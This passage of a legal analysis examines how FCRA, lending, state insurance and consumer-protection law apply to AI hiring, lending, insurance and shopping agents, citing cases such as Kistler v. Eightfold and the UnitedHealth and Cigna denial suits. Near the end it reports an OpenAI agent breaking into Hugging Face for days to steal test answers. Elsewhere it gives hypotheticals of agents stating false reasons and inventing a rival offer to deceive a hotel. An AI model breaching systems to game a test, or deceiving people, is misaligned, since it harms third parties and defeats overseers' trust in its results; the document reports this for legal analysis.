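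The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency because it takes a fee, gathers information from several places, evaluates it, and supplies the result to employers for hiring. They say it never obtained the employers' certifications and that applicants had no chance to see or correct what it reported. They do not have to show that their own scores were wrong or, unlike the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, that the software discriminated against anyone.

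Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026) and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. It argued that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses, for employers' internal use, information that consumers provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply, Eightfold said that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers on applicants from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

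This defence makes a factual claim and a legal one. Whether Eightfold uses outside data is a question of fact, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations about it are true. The legal claim, that employers do the assembling and Eightfold only supplies the tool, could end the case at this stage. The related argument in Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, that a vendor does not assemble information "for the purpose" of furnishing reports, could also end it.

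Jon Polenberg, a Florida business lawyer, makes the fullest public case for Eightfold's side in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He says courts should decide who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system ran. He argues that AI tools produce output only when someone activates them, so the developer does not choose whom to assess and does not furnish a report. Otherwise, he says, any company that builds an AI tool would be responsible for everything its customers did with it. He would leave new rules to legislatures.

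His questions are useful, but the argument about activation would also exempt credit bureaus, which send a report when a bank asks for one and are clearly covered by the Act. The argument also fits agents less well than ordinary software. An employer that tells an agent to find ten good candidates has started the process, but the agent may decide to search for an applicant's name and choose which pages to rely on, within limits the vendor designed. It is then hard to say that the employer alone gathered the information.

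*Zabriskie* gives Eightfold a stronger argument, though its facts differ. Fannie Mae had an interest in the mortgages it might buy, but Eightfold has no similar interest in the jobs. If the allegations are true, Eightfold also adds its own information to what the employer provides. On those facts the plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, but the question is close, and their argument would be considerably weaker if the outside data turned out to be a minor feature that few customers use.

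Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by about the beginning of September, according to Epstein Becker Green, and appears not to have ruled by mid-October. Eightfold is the only defendant, but if its scores are consumer reports, employers that rejected people based on them without the required disclosure and notices have probably broken the Act too.

### The consumer bureau's circular

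In 2024 the CFPB had taken a position close to the plaintiffs' in a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in employment, which the complaint quotes at length. In the CFPB's view, a developer that sells scores to employers could "assemble" or "evaluate" consumer information if it used data from anywhere other than the employer receiving the score, including other customers or public sources. It could also do so by collecting consumer data to train the algorithm that produces the scores.

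The point about outside data follows the statute fairly closely. The point about training is weaker, because the training data mostly concern people other than the applicant being assessed. A vendor that trained its tool on a million old applications has assembled information on consumers, but it is not obvious that it did so to report on any of them. If training were enough, almost every vendor of an AI hiring tool would be a consumer reporting agency, since few could build their tools without such data.

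The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw reports. The circular had never bound a court, and withdrawing it did not change the statute. After *Loper Bright*, courts would have had to interpret the statute themselves even if the circular had stayed in place. The withdrawal matters more to how much a vendor could owe, because it affects whether a violation counts as wilful.

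### Three versions of the hiring agent

How the Act applies to the warehouse employer's hiring agent depends on who built it and what it reads.

| Version | Who handles the information | Is the score likely to be a consumer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Built in-house, using the employer's own data | The employer, which supplies nobody else | No |
| Bought from a vendor, using only the application | The vendor evaluates it, or the employer does with the vendor's tool | Probably not after *Zabriskie*, though the text leaves room for argument |
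| Bought from a vendor, adding web data | The vendor gathers and evaluates information the employer never had | Quite possibly, and *Kistler* may decide it |

The in-house agent stays outside the Act even if it searches the web. An employer could build a dossier on every applicant from social media, with the same kinds of mistakes that worried Congress in 1970, and owe none of the duties that a vendor selling the same dossier might owe. This distinction makes little sense from the applicant's side, and it may become more important as AI tools make it cheaper for employers to write their own software. The employer does take on the duties of a user of consumer reports if its agent buys a background report, and it could become a consumer reporting agency itself if it regularly sold its findings to other employers.

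If the vendor reads only the application, the applicant already knows what information it used, so part of the reason for the Act does not apply. An agent that misread her CV could still harm her, and she would have no right under the FCRA to find out. The position is less certain if the vendor keeps each employer's applications and uses them to judge applicants elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold does, because the assessment then uses information the employer did not supply.

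An agent that uses web data can repeat the classic credit bureau error of mixing up two people. When it looks up an applicant called Maria Garcia, it may find a court record about a different Maria Garcia and lower the applicant's score without telling anyone. The FCRA's accuracy and dispute rules are well suited to that mistake. A vendor that wants to avoid being subject to those rules can switch off web search and keep each customer's data separate, which would also protect applicants.

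### What 10,000 applicants could recover

For a wilful breach, a consumer can recover either her actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, along with legal fees and, if the court allows, punitive damages. If a vendor wilfully broke the rules for 10,000 applicants, statutory damages would total between $1 million and $10 million. The plaintiffs in *Kistler* describe the sum as payable for each violation, so two violations per applicant would double the range to between $2 million and $20 million. The vendor could reply that the Act makes it liable "to that consumer" for one amount, however many requirements it missed.

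The same sums grow quickly for a large vendor, as the National Law Review points out in discussing a database of a billion profiles. That figure overstates the exposure, though, because the proposed class includes only people in the US who applied for jobs and went through Eightfold's tools, and their number is not public.

A firm that breaches the Act negligently owes only actual losses and legal fees. Most rejected applicants could not prove any loss, since 590 of the 600 people who applied to the warehouse would have missed the shortlist anyway. So the value of such a case depends largely on showing wilfulness. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that wilfulness includes reckless disregard of the Act, but that a firm is not reckless if it followed a reasonable reading of unclear text, even a mistaken one. The Court took into account the lack of contrary guidance from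 the appeal courts and the FTC.

The plaintiffs cite the 2024 circular as proof that Eightfold knew the risk, but the applications they give dates for were made in July and December 2025, after the CFPB had withdrawn it. Eightfold can also cite *Zabriskie*. An employer that admits it used a consumer report has much less room to argue that a breach was not wilful. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the appeal court for the western states found a wilful breach where an employer had included a liability waiver in its disclosure form, because the Act plainly requires a document containing only the disclosure.

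California's 1975 statute has a more generous minimum of $10,000, but only for applicants who sue individually rather than in a class action. According to Fliegel and Simons (2026), in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, the state's appeal courts have split on whether an applicant must show a concrete injury to sue.

### Giving reasons for refusing credit

The main duty to give reasons for a credit decision falls on lenders, under a separate statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Fortune (2026) instead compared the Eightfold suit to a duty on credit rating agencies to tell people why they marked down a score. Employers have no equivalent duty to give reasons, so even if Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, an employer would have to show a rejected applicant the report but not explain the decision.

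A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty applies wherever the information came from, so a bank that keeps its lending agent in-house and outside the FCRA still has to comply. If the bank also relied on a consumer report, it must send the FCRA's adverse action notice too, and it can combine the two notices.

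Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, requires a lender to give its principal reasons. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, but it must disclose a principal factor even if the link to repaying a loan is unclear. The commentary gives the example of a car's age. In 2022 the CFPB said in a circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its algorithm is too complex to explain. That conclusion follows from the statute and the rule even without the circular.

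An agent built on a language model will readily list reasons for a decision, but Turpin and colleagues' experiments showed that these may not be the real ones. Suppose a freelance designer asks for an $8,000 loan. The bank's agent reads a year of her bank statements, notices that two clients paid late, and finds a news story saying that her largest client is close to bankruptcy. It refuses the loan and gives "irregular income" as the reason. If it was the news story that led the agent to refuse, the bank has sent her an inaccurate notice. She will spend months evening out her income when she could have told the bank that she stopped working for that client in the spring.

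Running the application again with one fact changed can show whether that fact affected the decision, as it can for job applicants, but it can also miss facts that mattered. The late payments and the news story might each be enough to make the agent refuse. If the bank removed only one of them, the agent would still refuse because of the other, so neither would appear to matter even though both did. The bank would have to remove them together to see the effect, and a file with thirty facts has 435 pairs to test, before counting groups of three.

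Lenders also tend to choose reasons from a standard list, which has entries for income, debts and length of employment but none for a client's reported financial trouble. Choosing the nearest entry is quick but can make the notice untrue. An agent that can look anywhere will more often find reasons that aren't on the list than a conventional scoring model with fixed inputs will.

The safest design lets the agent collect and read documents but leaves the decision to a fixed scoring rule with a known set of inputs. The bank can then take its reasons for a refusal from the rule. The agent might still misread a payslip, but a notice giving low income as the reason would at least tell the designer what to check in her application. A bank that lets the agent decide has to find out why the agent refused each application, and may not manage this within the 30 days.

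## Applying state insurance law to agents that price, sell and settle claims

State regulation of insurers starts much earlier than a lender's duty to give reasons, which begins only after the lender refuses somebody. State officials license the people who sell policies, review many of the rates, examine company files and discipline insurers that mishandle claims. If existing law can control AI agents in any field, it should be able to in insurance, because officials can demand records without waiting for an injured customer to work out what happened. State insurance codes cover pricing well but leave a gap in selling. They fit claims handling almost perfectly, except where federal law displaces them, as it often does in health coverage.

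### Pricing and underwriting

In most states, rates for car and home insurance must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it charges different prices to people who present the same risk, a narrower meaning of discrimination than in employment law. It may generally charge 19-year-old drivers more because they have more accidents. Life insurers must treat people of the same class and life expectancy alike.

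Suppose a car insurer lets an agent set premiums. Two drivers have the same age, car, address and record, but the agent finds online that one of them works nights. It quotes her $1,400 and the other driver $1,100. Even if the insurer could prove that night workers crash more often, it would break the law in any state that requires insurers to file their rates and charge what they filed, because its filing doesn't mention night shifts. If the agent knocks $100 off to close the sale, the insurer may also break the ban on rebating, which means offering a buyer an inducement that the policy doesn't contain.

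An agent may also quote the same driver $1,100 on Monday and $1,250 on Tuesday. If the driver's risk has not changed, no accident statistics can justify the difference. As in lending, the safest design uses a formula with known inputs to set the final price. An insurer that charges more because of a consumer report must also give the customer an FCRA notice.

### Selling and the producer's licence

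State law calls insurance agents and brokers "producers". Most states' licensing rules follow a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance officials draft common rules. Under the model act, a person needs a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. A "person" is either an individual, who normally must pass an exam, or a business, which must name a licensed individual responsible for its compliance. Software is neither, so it cannot hold a licence, which leaves open whether the firm behind it needs one.

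A comparison website whose AI agent recommends a policy and arranges the purchase plainly needs a producer's licence. An insurer selling its own policies does not, because the model act exempts insurers. That exemption did little harm when insurers could sell only through people, since the employees selling the policies generally needed licences. If an insurer replaces its call centre with an AI agent, then on the text of the model act nobody in the conversation needs a licence. The insurer is still responsible for misleading statements, and most states also require annuity recommendations to suit the buyer, but no one has had to show that the AI agent understands the product.

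A consumer's agent is harder to classify. Soliciting means urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating includes advising a buyer on the terms of a particular contract, if the adviser also sells insurance or "obtains insurance from insurers for purchasers". An assistant that only explains what a travel policy covers falls outside both definitions. If it then buys the policy with the traveller's card, its supplier arguably obtains insurance for a purchaser, as a broker does.

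The supplier would reply that the traveller bought the policy and the assistant only filled in the form, much as a web browser does. That argument seems right where the traveller chose the policy. It is much weaker where the assistant picked the insurer, and weakest where the supplier earns a commission, which insurers may not pay to unlicensed sellers. So it would make sense for a regulator to start by finding out who pays the supplier and for what.

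### A claim denied in eight seconds

Most states have an unfair claims settlement statute based on another NAIC model. Among other things, an insurer may not refuse to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation, and it must promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation of any denial.

Suppose the traveller buys insurance in April for the weekend in Lisbon and cancels two days before departure because of an emergency appendix operation. They claim $1,900 and upload the hospital's discharge summary. In eight seconds, the insurer's agent reads the summary, finds the words "intermittent abdominal pain since March", matches them to the policy's exclusion for pre-existing conditions, and emails a denial.

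The insurer has breached the duty to investigate. Appendicitis usually develops over a day or two, so pain in March may have had nothing to do with it, and any competent claims handler would have asked the surgeon. The speed is only evidence of the breach. If the policy had expired a month before the trip, the agent could have checked the date and properly denied the claim in eight seconds. The agent's abilities also weaken the insurer's position, because a handler with 80 files might plead lack of time, but an agent with an email account can write to the surgeon immediately and keep the file open until she replies. The explanation in the denial letter is probably a second breach, since it presents a guess about the cause as a fact.

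Under the NAIC's model act, a regulator must show that the insurer either acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or denied claims improperly often enough to indicate a general business practice. A general practice is hard to prove against a department of human handlers with different habits. An agent applies the same instructions to every file, so an examiner could ask for all the claims that the agent took less than a minute to deny as pre-existing, without sending anyone a question. A few hundred such denials would look like a general practice.

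The traveller has fewer legal options. Many states don't let policyholders sue under the claims statute, so the traveller is left with a contract claim for the $1,900 and, in many states, a claim that the insurer acted in bad faith. Bad faith commonly requires proof that the insurer had no reasonable basis for the denial and knew this or recklessly ignored it. An insurer that never checked a sample of its agent's denials would have trouble arguing that it had merely made a mistake.

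### The NAIC's bulletin and its examination tool

In its model bulletin on AI, adopted on 4 December 2023, the NAIC (2023) reminded insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024) lists marketing, sales, underwriting, pricing, claims and fraud detection among the ways insurers were already using AI. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems, make senior managers accountable for it, and match controls to the harm each system could do. It should also vet outside vendors, seek contractual rights to audit them, and keep records it can give to examiners. The bulletin's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers agents without naming them.

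The NAIC model bulletin does not make any new conduct unlawful. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, the drafters deliberately left bias and harm undefined and focused on "adverse consumer outcomes", which the bulletin defines as decisions that hurt a consumer in a way that already violates insurance standards. The bulletin has no authority of its own, and each state chooses whether to issue it. The NAIC (2026) counted 24 states and the District of Columbia that had done so by 1 May 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, which leaves 22 states with neither. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use* found no sign of significant enforcement by the spring of 2025.

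The NAIC has since built a tool to help examiners check how insurers use AI. Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) describes four exhibits, covering how much AI a company uses, how it governs it, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), some used the tool in scheduled examinations and others as a separate questionnaire. The article stresses that the tool is not a new insurance law. Four of the twelve states (California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana) had not adopted the bulletin, but they didn't need to because the power to examine insurers comes from the older codes. The working group planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn and hoped to adopt a final version at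 the NAIC's fall meeting.

The life insurers' trade association had asked the working group to leave out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. The regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). An insurer therefore cannot avoid the examiner's questions by adding a person at the end of the process, as a European employer can try to do under Article 22.

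The NAIC's work on agents has barely begun. Alston & Bird reports a presentation to a working group meeting on insurers' use of agentic AI, but the bulletin and the tool remain general. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* says regulators want to know a system's purpose, data sources, validation and change history, and whether the company can audit and explain an outcome. These questions suit a scoring model, but to examine the travel insurer's agent, an official would also need to know which records it could open, whom it could contact, and what it did on each claim.

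Insurers often cannot answer such questions about software they bought. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2025) describes a draft NAIC framework under which outside suppliers of data and models would register with state insurance departments, giving regulators direct access to those suppliers.

### Two lawsuits over automated denials

The two best-known lawsuits over automated denials concern simpler software than agents. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care she will need after a serious illness or injury. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, which the plaintiffs describe as flagging treatments that don't match pre-set criteria so that doctors can deny them in batches. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". On these descriptions, nH Predict is a scoring tool and PxDx is a matching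 rule, and neither is an agent because neither chooses its own steps. But the issue in both cases is whether software took a decision that the insurer had promised to leave to a doctor, and that issue will be the same for agents.

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs had bought Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the federal health programme for older people. They allege that staff had to follow nH Predict's estimates or risk dismissal, and that patients who lost their care got worse or, in some cases, died. They also allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, but that figure covers only appealed denials, so it cannot show how many of the others were wrong. The company says the tool does not make coverage determinations, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

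The Cigna plaintiffs allege that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Both courts ruled in early 2025 on which claims could go ahead.

| Claim | Insurer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith implied in it | UnitedHealth | Survived |
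| Insurance bad faith; unjust enrichment | UnitedHealth | Pre-empted by federal Medicare law |
| State unfair claims and unfair competition statutes | UnitedHealth | Pre-empted by federal Medicare law |
| Benefits owed under the plan | Cigna | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the benefits |
| Breach of fiduciary duty under federal benefits law | Cigna | Survived for plaintiffs whose claims went through PxDx |
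| California unfair competition law | Cigna | Survived, but not for plaintiffs who sued too late or whose claims bypassed PxDx |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused the UnitedHealth plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process. They alleged that the company issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process, so that no case ever became ready for court. The judge then considered whether each of their legal claims covered the same ground as the federal rules. The claims under state claims-handling statutes did, because those statutes essentially require reasonable standards for evaluating insurance claims promptly and individually, and federal rules already govern how Medicare Advantage plans make decisions. Federal law therefore preempted these statutes,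 which contain the same duty that the travel insurer breached.

The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court can compare that promise with what happened without judging whether any denial was reasonable. DLA Piper (2025) thinks this has made more suits possible. Their basis is narrow, though, because an insurer could remove it by changing that sentence in its documents, if federal regulators allowed it, and keep using the same software. Other state-law claims about these plans remain hard to bring. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over UnitedHealth's marketing of them (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

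Cigna's case falls under ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefit plans. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors signed off the denials. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge did so even while assuming that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard of review.

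ERISA also overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. The judge held that a California statute requiring a clinician to decide medical necessity falls within that exception because it changes the bargain an insurer may offer. This helps policyholders more than the Medicare ruling does, but Cigna had not raised a second kind of pre-emption, which bars state claims that duplicate ERISA's own remedies, so another insurer could still raise it. The exception also doesn't apply to plans in which the employer pays claims from its own funds and hires an insurer only to run the plan. Most American workers with employer health coverage are in such plans.

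Neither court has decided whether the insurer broke the law. In March 2026 the Minnesota court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgment, but not the source code or underlying data. The order also covers the records of the company's internal AI review board. The plaintiffs must ask the court to certify a class by 31 December 2026, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) calls for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. UnitedHealth has sought to add a filed-rate defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Under that doctrine, courts generally won't refund customers part of a price that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs want part of their premiums back, so the defence could reduce what they recover.

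The Cigna case is at a similar stage. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and two named plaintiffs remain. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their class certification brief by 29 October and that briefing run until March 2027. Three of the original plaintiffs had lost their claims about PxDx because they had no evidence to rebut a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that the process always generates a particular letter and that they had received none.

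### Small additions to the old codes

Some states have amended their insurance and health plan codes instead of relying on the old wording. The clinician statute in the Cigna case shows why an amendment can be worthwhile even when the old wording works. It provides that "no individual", other than a licensed physician or other competent health professional, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Read literally, the ban doesn't apply to software, because software is not an individual. Cigna didn't make that argument and instead argued that its doctors had made the decisions. Since January 2025, an amendment has barred a health plan's AI tool from itself denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must also take account of the patient's own history and circumstances.

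Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed comparable laws in 2025, though they differ on how far software may influence the result. Texas bars an automated system from making an adverse determination even in part. Arizona requires the reviewing clinician to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Texas rule is easier to apply to an agent that drafts the denial for a doctor to sign. Under the Arizona rule, a court would have to find out how much thought the doctor gave the claim, which would be easy to judge after a 1.2-second review but might not be after a five-minute one. None of these laws is likely to help the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because Medicare law would probably displace them as well.

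Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021 and separate from the state's general AI Act, adds a discrimination rule for insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media, or algorithms that rely on it. The traditional test generally treats a factor that predicts losses as fair even if it raises prices mostly for one racial group. Under the Colorado statute, an insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of the data correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected trait and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that trait, beyond what the link to losses and costs can reasonably explain.

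An agent free to search the web is likely to find such factors without anyone choosing them. Colorado's first regulation under the statute, in force since November 2023, requires life insurers to have a governance and risk management framework for outside data and the models that use it. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) describes Colorado's rules as more prescriptive than the NAIC bulletin. Amendments in October 2025 extended Colorado's rules to car and health insurers.

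Neither kind of amendment helps the traveller. Colorado's rules don't yet extend to travel insurance, and the clinician laws apply to health plans and the firms that review care for them. The travel insurer's agent also made a medical judgment when it linked the pain in March to the operation, but no doctor was required to see the file. The traveller still depends on the insurer's older duty to investigate.

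## Applying unfair and deceptive practices law to agents

An online shop whose agent wrongly refuses a refund must obey general consumer law, even though it has no insurance commissioner overseeing it and no claims-handling code to follow when it investigates. In the United States, that means the federal and state bans on unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP laws). In Britain, it mainly means the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

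Authorities have used UDAP laws against AI companies for false claims about what a product can do, misleading or dangerous output, and, only recently, harmful acts by agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted twelve FTC cases over false AI claims between 2024 and August 2025. The FTC's later case against Cox Media Group and Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies bring the total to at least 14.

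| Complaint | Known US actions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about an AI product | At least 14, of which the FTC brought 13 | Mostly settlements |
| Misleading or dangerous statements by the product | Nine state suits against OpenAI, which also allege false claims | Pending |
| Harmful acts by an agent | No suit on this ground alone; an FTC investigation and a Florida request for an injunction | No ruling found |

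Few of these actions involve an agent, partly because agents are new and partly because it is much easier to prove that an advertisement is false than that software acted unfairly.

### The American and British tests

A statement or omission is deceptive under federal law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what she buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

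A practice can be unfair without any statement if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. In *Orkin v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a pest control company that had raised the annual fees of about 200,000 customers whose contracts fixed those fees. The increases were small for each customer but brought in over $7 million.

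Some states use looser wording than the FTC, which dropped immorality as a separate ground for unfairness in 1980. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on the three-part unfairness test but also calls the company's conduct "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous".

Until February 2026, New York's main consumer statute banned only deceptive practices. The FAIR Business Practices Act, signed in December 2025, extended the ban to unfair and abusive practices, though only the state's attorney general can enforce the extension. A company acts abusively if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance on it. A person who lets an assistant do her shopping relies on it heavily. If the assistant steered her towards whichever shops paid its supplier most, the attorney general could treat that as abusive even if everything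 the assistant told her was true.

British law has no test that weighs injury against benefits. Under the 2024 Act, a practice is unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that she would not otherwise have taken, and it is misleading, aggressive or falls short of the care a trader reasonably owes consumers. Those decisions include whether to use a contractual right, so the Act still applies when a customer tries to return something. A practice is aggressive if it relies on harassment, coercion or undue influence, and making people take onerous steps to use their rights is one sign of this. The Act also bans some practices whatever their effect.

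American and British rules on unfair practices differ when an agent harms someone without affecting her decisions. If a shop's agent emails a customer's order history to a stranger, an American regulator can argue that this was unfair. The British Act probably doesn't cover it, because the email didn't affect the customer's decisions, although the UK GDPR does.

### False claims about what an agent can do

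Air AI sold small businesses a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. The FTC (2025) sued the company and its owners in August 2025, alleging that some customers lost as much as $250,000. According to the FTC, customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask, which made the product nearly impossible to use. If that is right, the product followed a script and was not the agent Air AI advertised.

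Most of the complaint, though, concerned promises about money. The FTC alleged that Air AI told customers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, guaranteed refunds, and then rarely paid them. The FTC relied on the ban on deception and on its rules on telemarketing and selling business opportunities. The proposed settlement bans Air AI from selling any business opportunity and includes a judgment of $18 million. Because the company and its operators could not pay that, the operators will pay $50,000, a fifth of what the worst-hit customers each allegedly lost.

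DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", came almost as close to selling an agent. It offered to fight parking tickets and cancel subscriptions for customers. The FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 in a settlement that became final in 2025. In a case further from agents, the FTC (2026) required Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

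The Texas case shows how hard it is to back up an advertised error rate. The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records and drafts notes for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two figures are equal, and their meaning depends on which mistakes the company counts as critical or severe.

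The state alleged under its consumer protection law that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this and paid nothing, but agreed to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it. That is a sensible remedy, because proving that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000 would be very expensive. To be 95% confident of it, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

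Claims about general-purpose agents are vaguer. Florida quotes OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT agent, in which the company told people they could use it to "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries". Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks while knowing that it often gives inaccurate information. OpenAI could answer that reasonable people know a product can book trips and still make mistakes. That answer would be stronger if its advertisements had mentioned the mistakes, but Florida alleges that the ones it cites did not.

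### Misleading statements made by an agent

A company writes its own advertisements, but nobody there sees an agent's statement before the customer does. This makes little difference under deception law, which doesn't require intent. Regulators and courts already treat an agent's words as the company's, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. A notice at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to help the company much, because a customer who asks a shop's agent for the last day to return a coat, and gets a date, will reasonably act on it.

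The nine state suits come closest to testing this, but they concern a chatbot's conversations, not an agent's dealings with customers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seeking an injunction and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The Florida statute counts violations the defendant should have known about as wilful. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then gave them dangerous medical advice and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for younger users and that no system can be perfect.

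These suits could be expensive. They followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But if the states win mainly because of what OpenAI said about safety, the judgments will do little to clarify when an agent's own words count as deception by the company.

In Britain, the CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 is more detailed and treats agents the same way as employees. Under it, a business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. If its agent recommends deals, the business should also disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers.

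The traveller's assistant would often fail that last test. Suppose it says it has found the cheapest flight to Lisbon, but it searched only the four airlines that pay its supplier a commission. That statement is misleading under both countries' laws, and the traveller would have trouble noticing because they used the assistant to avoid searching themselves.

Consumer law is much less useful when the assistant misleads a business on its user's behalf. Suppose a traveller's assistant rings a small hotel and invents a lower offer from the place next door to get a discount. The traveller isn't in trade, and the hotel isn't a consumer in the ordinary sense. American law sometimes protects small businesses, as it did Air AI's customers, but those customers had bought something from the company that misled them. The hotel bought nothing from the assistant's supplier, so its owner would probably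 have to rely on the ordinary law of misrepresentation.

### Harmful acts by an agent

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test it was taking. The intrusion lasted several days. State attorneys general cited Hugging Face's finding that the agent had carried out more than 17,000 "attacker actions" in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August.

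The FTC has since opened an investigation that the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The FTC has not accused any company of breaking the law. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It also plans to compel executives to answer questions.

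Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told a conference in September that people wouldn't blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do, and that existing law should come before new law. Zweifel-Keegan's opinion piece *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. That seems a good prediction of what investigators will ask for, but a conference remark doesn't oblige companies to keep logs.

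Ferguson took a narrower view in the case of Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. When the FTC obtained an order against the company in 2024, he dissented, arguing that the FTC had to prove substantial and unavoidable injury and should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general tool. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the order in 2025.

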